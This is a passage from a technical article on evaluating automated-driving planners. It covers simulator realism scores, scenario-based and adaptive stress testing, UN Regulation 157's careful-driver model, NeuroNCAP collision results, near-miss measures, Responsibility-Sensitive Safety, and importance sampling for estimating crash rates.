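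Lin then simulated each model with one other car in the target lane. Both cars started 70 metres before the weaving section and held speeds between 20 and 75 mph. Lin ran each combination of speeds 100 times. Collisions occurred only when the cars had the same speed, and every same-speed run at 50 mph or above ended in a collision.

The models' inputs may explain this. The exit model used the car's speed, sideways speed, position in the weaving section and speed relative to the other car. The joining model used sideways speed, position and sideways distance to the other car. Neither used the distance to the other car along the road, because it had no significant effect on drivers' decisions in Lin's statistical analysis. When the speeds were equal, the cars stayed side by side, and the models could not distinguish a car alongside from one far behind. The data contained only completed lane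 changes, not cases in which a driver gave up because the lane was occupied.

The simulation was crude, and a real driver alongside might have braked. Still, the simulation exposed a serious fault that the accuracy and AUC had not, and that fault does not depend on the simulator's details.

The project could not get approval for a track test with a second physical car because the models were not collision-free. Instead, the real car, a Lincoln MKZ, drove against a "ghost" car that existed only in software and transmitted its position to the MKZ. No virtual collisions occurred in the demonstrations. This kind of test uses a real car's steering, brakes and response times, but it does not test the sensors or show how a human driver would react. A few demonstrations without a collision also do not outweigh the simulated collisions at equal speeds.

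### Checking a simulator against real driving

The best-known test of simulated traffic is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A program receives the start of a recorded scene and generates many possible continuations. The tester calculates how likely the recorded outcome was, given those continuations. If the simulated cars nearly always keep gaps of 10 to 15 metres but the recorded car kept 40, the program scores poorly for distance. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes nine such measures, which cover motion, interaction with other road users and position on the road. Their weighted average is a realism score between 0 and 1.

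*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 test. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a score of 0.7145 for a learned model on the 2025 test. The measure changes every year, so the difference is not purely an improvement in realism. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the 2025 version added red-light violations and changed how time to collision is calculated.

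A higher realism score also does not guarantee fewer collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares models trained by driving among copies of themselves with a model trained to imitate 52 days of human driving. The self-play models scored 0.68 for realism without human data and 0.725 with a little of it. The imitation model scored 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks.

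A more basic limitation for testing a planner is that the traffic program in Waymo's challenge also controls the ego vehicle, so it can coordinate all the cars. When Zhang and colleagues removed that control in the ReactSim-Bench experiments, collisions that other vehicles caused with the ego vehicle rose from about 0.01 to 0.14 per scenario for the three networks that matched the recordings best. *SimNet* (2021) uses a simpler test of responsiveness, which places a stationary car in front of a moving one and counts how often the moving car fails to stop.

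Realism scores measure only the traffic. To test the whole simulator, researchers can run the same drive in simulation and in reality. In the 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 132 of the 235 studies made such a direct or matched comparison. But only 55 compared their results with a reference in which the scene, the sensing and the control of the car were all real. In more than 60% of the studies, the reference did not include steering and braking. A study can therefore show that its camera images are realistic without showing that a car would behave the same way on the road as in simulation.

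*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tests two driving systems on a small vehicle in four set-ups: entirely in software, with the real vehicle in a simulated world, in a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and entirely in reality. Comparing neighbouring set-ups can show whether a difference comes from the vehicle's movement or from its sensors.

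Paired tests can also correct a simulator's results. *Sim2Val* (2025) recreates events from road tests of a driving model in simulation by replaying two seconds of each recording and then letting the model drive for eight. Suppose the car's average distance from the lane centre was 0.30 metres in 100 road events and 0.28 metres when the simulator recreated them, but 0.25 metres in 10,000 other simulated events of the same kind. The 100 road events were apparently harder than usual, which added 0.03 metres to their average, so a better estimate for the road is 0.27 metres. This correction does not require an accurate simulator, as long as the simulator's errors are consistent.

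The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the simulated and real results. If simulated events are plentiful, the correction can reduce the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² times its original value. With a correlation of 0.8, 100 road events would be as informative as about 280 without the correction. *Sim2Val* reports a high correlation for distance from the lane centre and distance to the nearest road user. In a separate experiment on nuPlan's overall score, ρ² was 0.57 at intersections and 0.52 near long vehicles, so the method could remove at most a little over half of the variance.

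Collisions are much harder to check this way. If none of the 100 road events included one, the tester cannot calculate a correlation for collisions, even if the simulator closely reproduces the car's position in its lane.

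## Scenario-based testing

Collisions are rare in everyday traffic, so a simulator that only reproduces such traffic needs a very large number of runs to produce a collision. In scenario-based testing, engineers deliberately set up dangerous situations and run the model through each one, in simulation or on a test track.

### From a description to a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) distinguishes three levels of detail. For a cut-in, they could look like this:

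- A functional scenario describes the situation in words. On a motorway, a slower car in the next lane cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle.
- A logical scenario gives each parameter a range. The ego vehicle travels at 22 to 40 m/s, the other car is 2 to 20 m/s slower, and the gap is 5 to 50 metres.
- A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example 30 m/s, 10 m/s slower and 25 metres. Only a concrete scenario can run as a test.

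A logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so testers have to choose which to run. One way is to take ten evenly spaced values of each parameter and run every combination.

| Parameters | Runs | Time at 10 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ego speed, relative speed and gap | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Also the other car's sideways speed | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| Also its braking | 100,000 | 12 days |
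| Also the grip of the road | 1,000,000 | 116 days |

More computers shorten the wait, but each new parameter still multiplies the work by ten.

Leaving parameters out can change a scenario test's result. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) simulated 362 cut-ins from highD with four driver models at ten headways, once with the other car's recorded motion and once with a simplified version. How often the two versions agreed on a pass or a failure depended on the driver model, the pass criterion and the parameters kept in the simplified version. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) reports that extra parameters reproduce real events better.

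### Where the scenarios come from

Crash databases show which situations injure people. *Centaur* (2025) presents navsafe, a test set built by searching NAVSIM's recordings for situations that match NHTSA's list of common pre-crash scenarios. But crash records describe human drivers' failures. They leave out near misses, and automated vehicles can crash in ways that human drivers don't, as Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) note in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*.

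Recorded traffic provides many examples of realistic speeds and gaps. Zhao's team used 403,581 lane changes recorded by instrumented cars in Michigan, and in 173,692 of them the car behind was gaining on the car that had moved in front of it. But very few recorded events are dangerous. De Gelder and Op den Camp found 2,992 cut-ins in highD, but only 362 involved a clearly slower car and a headway under two seconds. None of the recordings contained a collision or near-collision, so the researchers had to shorten the headways artificially.

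Experts can add situations that nobody has recorded, such as a sensor failing during a lane change, but they can only list what they think of. An automated search can find failures that are in neither the recordings nor the experts' lists. But it may also find situations that would almost never happen on a road, or that cause a failure only because of a fault in the simulator.

### Adaptive stress testing

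Adaptive stress testing searches for plausible failures. Researchers first developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. In a lane-change test, for example, the search could control the car behind the ego vehicle in the new lane.

1. The simulation starts from a fixed situation.
2. Every half second, the search algorithm chooses a disturbance, in this case an acceleration for the car behind. It could also add errors to the ego vehicle's sensor readings.
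3. The driving model responds as it normally would, and the simulator moves both cars.
4. The algorithm receives a reward. Each disturbance lowers the reward according to how improbable it is in normal traffic, measured by the logarithm of its probability. A run that ends without a collision also incurs a large penalty, which is larger the further apart the cars stayed.
5. Over thousands of runs, the algorithm learns to choose disturbances that earn a higher reward. It is usually a form of reinforcement learning or tree search.
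6. The result is the most probable sequence of disturbances it has found that ends in a collision.

Suppose accelerations in normal traffic follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². Each time step with acceleration a then adds a²/2 to a sequence's penalty. If the car behind accelerates at 3 m/s² for two steps, the penalty is 9. Accelerating at 1 m/s² for six steps gains the same speed with a penalty of 3. If both sequences end in a collision, the gentler one is about 400 times as likely (e⁶), so the search ranks it higher.

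The method finds a likely failure but does not estimate how often the model fails overall. If it finds no collision, the model may be safe in that situation, or the search may have been too short.

Thousands of runs take a lot of computing time when a planner drives from camera images. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) needed 1.4 hours on a graphics processor to generate one 5.4-second clip. They therefore replaced the planner's image-processing part with a small network that takes the positions of road users as input, then adjusted an attacking car's steering and acceleration until it was likely to hit the ego vehicle. This search keeps the attacker's motion physically realistic but, unlike adaptive stress testing, does not account for how probable that motion is.

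The search used simplified versions of two planners and found different weaknesses in each. Attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included oncoming cars and cars braking in front. When the researchers generated images for 50 attacks on each planner and tested the real planners on them, DiffusionDrive hit the attacker in 26 and SparseDrive in 32. The search probably missed other weaknesses, because on ordinary recordings the simplified planners reproduced only 54 to 57% of the collisions in the real planners' plans.

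### Deciding what counts as a pass

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that a scenario becomes a test case only when it has pass/fail criteria. The simplest criterion is that the ego vehicle does not collide. De Gelder and Op den Camp also used two stricter criteria that catch near misses. One required the time to collision (TTC) to stay above one second. The other limited how close the car came to the point where braking could no longer prevent a collision.

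A car that brakes for no reason could pass all three. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) therefore pairs each hazard scene with a matching scene without a hazard. To pass, a planner has to avoid the collision in the hazard scene and raise no false alarm in the other.

A no-collision rule can also be too strict, since some collisions are unavoidable. Seyam and colleagues discarded 15% of their attacks because they found no path that kept the ego vehicle at least 4 metres from the attacker after a one-second reaction delay. Regulators have instead compared the system with a human driver.

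### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the vehicle within a motorway lane. It took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, and originally applied only up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

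The regulation requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide which are preventable, it describes a "competent and careful" driver in three types of scenario, one of which is the cut-in. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, set out how this driver responds:

1. The driver notices the cut-in when the other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
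2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, or 1.15 seconds in all.
3. The driver brakes only if the TTC is below two seconds, and otherwise waits until it is.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there.

These figures determine the smallest gap at which the driver can avoid a collision. If the other car holds its speed and the ego vehicle is closing at v metres per second, the gap at step 1 must be at least

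1.45v + v²/15.2 − 0.1 metres.

The 1.45 seconds are the reaction time plus half the time the brakes take to build up.

The regulation also has a simpler rule for cut-ins, which De Gelder and Op den Camp model as braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds. That requires a gap of 0.35v + v²/12 when the other car enters the lane. According to the legal website Lexploria's copy of the original text, the rule applies only if the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Adding 0.72v to the gap to account for this time makes the two standards roughly comparable.

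| Closing speed | Gap the careful driver needs | Gap under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 8.8 m | 7.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 21.0 m | 19.0 m |
| 15 m/s | 36.5 m | 34.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 55.2 m | 54.7 m |

With a smaller gap, the collision counts as unpreventable. In Model B's dangerous merges from the earlier example, the car behind was 15 metres away and closing at 10 m/s. If an automated lane keeping system had been driving that car, neither standard would have required it to avoid the collision. A tester could use the same boundary to judge the car that changes lanes, and fail any model that pulls out where a careful driver behind could not stop in time. This would be only a minimum requirement, because it would still allow merges that force the driver behind to brake as hard as possible.

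Omitting one parameter from a scenario can change whether a collision counts as preventable. If the other car brakes at 2 m/s² as it cuts in, the careful driver needs 31 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s, not 21. A simplified scenario without that braking would therefore count a collision from 25 metres as preventable, although the careful driver could not have prevented the real one. The driver model is also open to interpretation. De Gelder and Op den Camp describe a version that brakes 0.6 seconds after the TTC falls below two seconds, which gives a different boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions.

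Olleja and colleagues tested whether the regulation's careful-driver model resembles real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. In each, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. They replaced the driver's reaction with the model's. The model generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three cases. A second driver model in the regulation, designed to anticipate danger and brake gently, usually braked much earlier than the real drivers had.

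The first model may therefore class as unavoidable some crashes that attentive people avoid. Choosing only near-crashes favours the human drivers, because any who crashed are missing from the sample. But only three of the 685 events the researchers sampled from were crashes, so this probably explains little of the difference.

### What ISO 34502 adds

Regulation 157 gives little explanation of why it uses these scenarios and parameters. ISO 34502, an international standard published in 2022 for automated driving on motorways and similar roads, provides a process for deriving them. It groups hazards by the part of the driving task they make difficult. Low sun can hide a car from the cameras (perception), another driver can cut in (traffic), and ice or a crosswind can push the ego vehicle off its path (vehicle control). A test that varies only speeds and gaps covers only the traffic group.

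Engineers then limit the parameters to reasonably foreseeable values and check whether a competent and careful driver could have prevented each collision. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines "reasonably foreseeable" as having a likelihood of occurring on the road above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold would include rarer cut-ins and make the test harder, so two companies could follow the same process and set different tests.

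### Nine collisions in ten runs

In April 2024, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues published *NeuroNCAP*, a closed-loop test modelled on the crash-avoidance tests of the European consumer programme Euro NCAP. They reconstructed 14 recorded nuScenes drives, removed the moving vehicles and inserted one vehicle on a collision course, about four seconds away. The inserted vehicle was stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, oncoming in that lane or crossing from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small variations. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

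| Planner | Stationary | Oncoming | Crossing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network only | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
| VAD, network only | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
| UniAD with path correction | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| VAD with path correction | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Simple braking rule | 9.6 | 100 | 100 | 69.9 |

The two networks crashed in about nine runs in ten, although VAD's average error on ordinary nuScenes driving was only 0.37 metres in the earlier offline comparison. UniAD normally includes the path correction described earlier, and with it crashed in 68.7% of runs.

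The braking rule applied the brakes whenever UniAD detected anything less than two seconds ahead. It avoided nine in ten of the stationary vehicles, so UniAD had usually detected the obstacle that its planned path ran into.

Ljungbergh and colleagues consider a model unsafe if it cannot handle all these scenarios, but they do not take passing them as proof that it drives well. The scenarios contain no pedestrians or rain, and the inserted vehicle never reacts to the ego vehicle. None of them is a cut-in, so even a perfect result would provide little evidence about lane changes.

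### Newer planners on the same test

Planners have improved since 2024. Four papers from the second half of 2026 report NeuroNCAP results before and after a change to a planner. *PrismAD* (July) divides planning among several specialised networks. Seyam and colleagues (October) retrained two planners on the attacks their search had found. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, November) retrains planners on ordinary recordings with a threatening vehicle inserted. *AutoVLA-D* (November) presents a vision-language model that plans a rough path before the final one.

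| Source | Planner | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PrismAD* | SparseDrive | 93.9% | 82.0% |
| *PrismAD* | DiffusionDrive | 51.9% | 44.1% |
| Seyam and colleagues | SparseDrive | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| Seyam and colleagues | DiffusionDrive | 37.5% | 19.2% |
| Theocharous and colleagues | SparseDrive | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| Theocharous and colleagues | UniAD | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| *AutoVLA-D* | Its own model | 49% | 36% |

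The starting figure for SparseDrive ranges from 28.0% to 93.9% across papers, so results from different papers are not comparable. Different planner versions or settings might explain the range. The before-and-after comparisons are more reliable because each comes from a single paper. The best result is still about one collision in eight runs.

Seyam and colleagues found that the original SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions, so detection is no longer the main problem. UniAD is another example of offline progress that barely carried over to driving. After Theocharous and colleagues retrained it, its plans for critical scenarios improved substantially in offline tests, but its collision rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

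A broader test, NavSafe-∞, has 280 scenarios in 28 categories, according to *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026). Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned models succeeded in 62% of cases, while a rule-based planner succeeded in 81%.

### Preparing for a known test

Zhao and colleagues warned in 2016 that developers can tune a vehicle to a fixed set of tests without making it safer elsewhere. In a clear example, Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on 50 scenes made with the scene generator of Challenger, an offline benchmark of dangerous situations. The model's collision rate on Challenger fell from 1.67% to 0.63%, but on NeuroNCAP it was 38.8%, compared with 37.5% before the training.

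Researchers can also tune a model to the test scenarios by choosing which trained version to report. Theocharous and colleagues found that SparseDrive's closed-loop results were best after the second of five training rounds and then got worse, so they reported the second-round version. They probably chose it using the same NeuroNCAP scenarios, which would make the 28.2% result somewhat optimistic.

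Hidden tests reduce this problem. A regulator could publish the logical scenario but draw the concrete ones at random and keep them secret. If a model passed all 300 of 300 such tests, its failure rate across the published ranges would probably be below 1%. Developers would still know that the tests involve a cut-in. If they could submit new versions repeatedly, they would also gradually learn what passes.

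### Situations missing from the list

Hidden tests don't help with a situation nobody has listed. For example, a list of collision scenarios would probably not include the ordinary right-angle turns that Gao and colleagues tested.

Coverage measures estimate how much a list of test scenarios leaves out. The simplest is the share of parameter combinations that the tests include, but this can reach 100% while whole types of situation are absent. A better check is to compare the list with real driving. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers can identify concrete scenarios in recorded drives and assign them to logical scenarios. If 970 of 1,000 recorded events fit the list, engineers can use the other 30 to decide which scenarios to add.

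Engineers can also use the recordings to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, this chance is roughly the share of events whose type has appeared only once. If five of the 1,000 events are the only ones of their type, the chance is about 0.5%. At one event per kilometre, a car would meet a new type of event about every 200 kilometres. The estimate applies only to the roads and weather in the recordings, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide events into types.

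### Common and rare failures

A pass rate weights every scenario equally, however often it occurs on the road. Suppose one model fails five of 100 scenarios, and each of those five occurs once in a million kilometres. Another model fails two, and each of those occurs once in 10,000 kilometres. The second model has the higher pass rate, 98% against 95%, but it would encounter scenarios it fails 200 times in a million kilometres, compared with five times for the first.

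Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism of worst-case searches, which can expose a weakness without showing how much risk it creates. They used field data from recorded lane changes to estimate how often each combination of speed, gap and TTC occurs, so a tester can weight each scenario by its frequency.

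## Risk-based testing

Risk-based testing takes account of how often a failure would occur and how much harm it would do. The risk of an event is its probability multiplied by its severity, and a model's total risk is the sum of these risks over all the ways it can cause harm.

Model B, from the earlier example, makes five dangerous lane changes in 10,000 seconds of driving. If one in 100 of the drivers behind fails to brake, it causes a crash about every 56 hours, at a closing speed of 10 m/s. Zhao and colleagues estimate the chance of a moderate to fatal injury from the speed difference Δv at impact:

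P(injury) = 1 / (1 + e^(6.69 − 0.1Δv))

Measuring Δv in km/h gives plausible values. At 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, the chance of injury is about 4%, so Model B would injure someone about once every 1,300 hours.

Accounting for severity can reverse a ranking based on the number of crashes alone. Ten crashes at 5 m/s would cause about 0.07 injuries on average, but two at 20 m/s would cause about 1.2.

The one-in-100 figure is the least reliable number in this calculation because it is invented. Testers can avoid inventing it by measuring how close a model comes to crashing in drives that end safely, or by estimating its crash rate in simulation.

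### Near misses in one lane change

Near misses are more common than crashes, and crash reports lack information about how the people involved behaved. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) lists TTC and post-encroachment time (PET) among the most common indicators. PET is the time between one road user leaving a crossing zone and another entering it.

Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out 20 metres in front of a car that is closing at 10 m/s. The TTC is 2 seconds. To avoid a collision, the driver behind has to brake at 10² / (2 × 20), or 2.5 m/s². If the driver takes one second to react, only 10 metres remain and the required braking rises to 5 m/s².

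Other lane changes with the same TTC can be much safer or much more dangerous.

| Closing speed | Gap | TTC | Braking needed at once | Braking needed after 1 s | Chance of injury if nobody brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 2 s | 1.25 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 0.7% |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 4% |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 2 s | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 62% |

Required braking distinguishes these cases better than TTC does, but the tester still has to decide how much braking is too much.

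### How much braking drivers accept

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Like Lane Change Decision Model for Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 30 drivers on a motorway near Xi'an, China, to judge how late a car could acceptably pull out in front of a faster one. In one trial, they approached a slower car in another lane and pressed a button at the last moment when that car could have pulled out without disturbing them. In the other, they watched a faster car approach from behind in the next lane and pressed the button at the last moment when they could safely have pulled out. Nobody changed lanes in either trial. The researchers calculated how hard the car behind would have had to brake, assuming a one-second reaction and 3.25 metres to spare.

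The median braking that participants accepted for the car behind was 0.50 m/s² when they were in that car and 1.42 m/s² when they were in the car ahead. Drivers were willing to make others brake almost three times as hard as they would accept themselves. This is a reason not to base a safety limit only on the choices of drivers who change lanes, which are what a model learns when it imitates them.

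Wang and colleagues derived two limits from these trials and ordinary driving on the same road. A lane change that requires up to 0.85 m/s² is "safe and polite", and one that requires more than that, up to 1.76 m/s², is safe but impolite. Above 1.76 m/s², the car should wait. The example lane change requires 7.4 m/s² by their formula.

Other standards are less demanding. The table shows the smallest acceptable gap at a closing speed of 10 m/s. The Gipps limit comes from an early lane-change model and here includes a one-second reaction time.

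| Standard | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| Careful driver in UN Regulation 157 | 21 m |
| Gipps, braking of at most 4 m/s² | 22.5 m |
| ISO 17387, TTC of at least 3 s | 30 m |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.76 m/s² | 42 m |
| Wang and colleagues, 0.85 m/s² | 72 m |

The 20-metre lane change fails all five limits, but a 25-metre one would pass two, so a near-miss count depends heavily on the chosen limit. *Quantitative Risk Indices for Autonomous Vehicle Training Systems* (2021) calls the definition of a near miss arbitrary because the term usually means a "sudden" manoeuvre labelled by hand.

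Wang and colleagues checked their limits against what drivers did. Unlike most of the recordings described earlier, theirs included abandoned lane changes, which they identified from head and eye movements, indicators and the surrounding traffic. The 1.76 m/s² limit agreed with the drivers in 91.1% of cases and the 0.85 m/s² limit in 88.8%. Here too, the more accurate limit apparently made more of the dangerous errors. It would have allowed 14.3% of the lane changes that drivers abandoned, compared with 5.0% for the lower limit. The paper defines its two error rates inconsistently, but only this reading of them fits the way they change with the limit.

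### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives a safe distance from assumptions about the worst that other drivers might reasonably do, rather than by asking drivers. The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

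For two cars travelling in the same direction, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car then reacts and brakes until it stops. The distance it needs is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its stopping distance and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

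If the rear car in the example lane change travels at 35 m/s and the front car at 25 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 35 + 1 + 114 − 39 = 111 metres. This is much longer than the gaps in the table because the standards used there do not assume that the front car will brake.

When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car has to make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds and must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than B or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a proof of the rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

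The proof depends on the parameters. If B is higher, the assumption fails less often, but the rear car has to keep further back. With no limit on B, the example distance rises to 150 metres, because the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values.

RSS also includes a rule against reckless cut-ins, but the rule does not require a gap so large that no other car has to adjust. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" describes that requirement as overcautious and likely to block traffic. Log replay imposes almost the same requirement, because the replayed cars never make room.

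Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to keep a car from causing crashes, but it cannot keep the car out of every crash. For example, a car in the middle lane with others on all sides cannot prevent them from driving into it. Its safety proof also covers only cars that follow its rules. The proof therefore applies to a car driven by a learned lane-change model only if a separate program checks the model's choices and overrides the unsafe ones, and that program needs accurate positions and speeds.

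### Do these measures predict crashes?

*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures on DeepAccident, a collection of simulated drives in which about a fifth of the four-second clips contain a collision. The table gives each measure's AUC for distinguishing the collision clips from the rest.

| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| FutureRisk, the researchers' own measure | 0.79 |
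| TTC, projecting each vehicle's current motion | 0.69 |
| PET | 0.67 |
| Learned from TTC and manoeuvre sequences | 0.66 |
| TTC, using the paths the vehicles then took | 0.65 |
| GSSM, which scores unusually small gaps | 0.57 |
| RSS | 0.53 |

RSS did little better than guessing, which would score 0.5. This is weak evidence against RSS as a driving rule. Drivers often follow more closely than RSS allows and don't crash, so a violation predicts a crash poorly, even if keeping the required distance would prevent one.

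The ranking also depends on the data. GSSM scored 0.82 and RSS 0.66 on clips from Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive has no collision labels, so Luo and colleagues labelled a clip as a collision if the vehicles' outlines overlapped.

FutureRisk combines a formula for the time a driver needs to react and brake with a neural network that adjusts the result. It scores a drive afterwards, using the whole four-second clip, so its score of 0.79 for identifying collisions does not measure how well it would warn of a crash. A version trained without examples of hard braking and swerving identified collisions slightly better (0.82) but was worse at grading near misses, as the correlation between its scores and the severity of evasive manoeuvres in collision-free clips fell from 0.28 to 0.08.

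In a small comparison of four planners, FutureRisk rated UniAD safer than VAD, although VAD had fewer collisions. The difference came almost entirely from one of the 15 clips. In that clip, UniAD crashed and scored 0.962, while VAD came within 3.4 metres of another vehicle and scored 0.975.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, used real crashes and near-crashes from two American studies of everyday driving. They argue that TTC fails because it assumes that everyone keeps moving as they are, and that measures like GSSM fail because they treat unusual situations as dangerous, although some unusual situations are safe and some common ones are not.

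Li and colleagues instead train a model on pairs of moments in which one is clearly riskier. A moment just before a crash is riskier than an earlier one in the same event, and a moment from a crash is riskier than one from normal driving. The model gives each moment a score R, and training raises the probability that it ranks the riskier one first, 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)), where R₁ is the score of the riskier moment and R₂ that of the other. Li and colleagues report fewer false alarms and earlier warnings than with existing measures. But the score only ranks moments by danger, so it cannot provide the probability that a risk calculation needs.

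To estimate crashes from near misses, a tester has to assume a ratio between them. If human drivers have 100 near misses for every crash and a model has 50 over the same distance, the model looks twice as safe. But if one in ten of the model's near misses ends in a crash, because it responds badly once something has gone wrong, it crashes five times as often as people do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the usual ratio of near misses to crashes holds in the rare, difficult cases.

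### How many runs a crash rate requires

The direct approach is to simulate many lane changes and count the crashes. Let γ be the probability of a crash in one run and n the number of runs.

1. Each run counts as 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, so its variance is γ(1 − γ).
2. The estimated crash rate is the average of n runs, so its standard error is √(γ(1 − γ) / n).
3. At 80% confidence, the margin of error is 1.28 standard errors.
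4. If that margin must be at most 20% of γ, then n has to be at least (1.28² / 0.2²) × (1 − γ) / γ. For small γ, this is about 41 / γ.

The tester has to keep running the simulation until it has produced about 41 crashes. If one lane change in 150,000 ends in a crash, that takes about 6.2 million runs. At 95% confidence with a 10% margin, it would take about 384 crashes and 58 million runs.

### Importance sampling

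Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur, then giving each one less weight. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerous, and a model crashes in a tenth of the dangerous ones and none of the others. Its crash rate is one in 100,000 cut-ins, so plain simulation needs 4.1 million runs.

The tester instead makes half of the simulated cut-ins dangerous. Dangerous cases then occur 5,000 times too often, so a crash in one counts as 1/5,000, or 0.0002, of a crash. In 1,000 runs, about 500 cut-ins are dangerous and about 50 end in a crash. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again one in 100,000. The same precision now takes about 780 runs.

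If a case has probability f in real traffic and f* in the test, its weight is f / f*. The weight cancels the change in frequency, so the weighted estimate equals the true crash rate on average for any f* that gives every possible crash some chance of occurring. A poor choice of f* only makes the estimate noisier.

The best choice would be to simulate nothing but crashes, each in proportion to its real frequency. To do that, the tester would already have to know the crash rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore approach it step by step, using the cross-entropy method:

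1. Simulate a batch of cut-ins, starting from realistic frequencies.
2. Keep the ones that ended in a crash, with their weights.
3. Set the average of the test distribution to the weighted average of those crashes, so that similar cut-ins become more common in the next batch.
4. Repeat. They used the result of the tenth round for conflicts.

They described each cut-in by the speed of the car changing lanes, the gap behind it and the time to collision (TTC). Of the 403,581 recorded lane changes, they used those in which the car behind was closing in on it. The simulated vehicle under test was the car behind, which used adaptive cruise control and an emergency braking system modelled on a 2011 Volvo.

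They estimated the rate of three kinds of event, with the 80% confidence and 20% margin above. A "conflict" meant the vehicle under test came within 30 feet (9 metres) of the other car's rear. For injuries, they multiplied each crash's weight by the chance of injury from the formula above, so that one estimate combined probability and severity.

| Event | Miles of ordinary driving needed | Miles simulated | Reduction |
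|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 times |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 times |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 times |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of these reductions. For conflicts, it cut the number of runs from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 came from leaving out uneventful driving. The instrumented cars met a relevant lane change every 7.64 miles, but each simulated lane change covered only about 70 metres. Any test that starts just before a cut-in, including the scenario tests described earlier, achieves this second reduction.

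The 364 runs also seem to exclude the search. Ten rounds of 100 runs for each of three speed ranges would add 3,000, so for a single vehicle the true saving on conflicts was probably less than half. For crashes, the search used 500 runs per round, which is negligible compared with the roughly 6.2 million that plain simulation would need.

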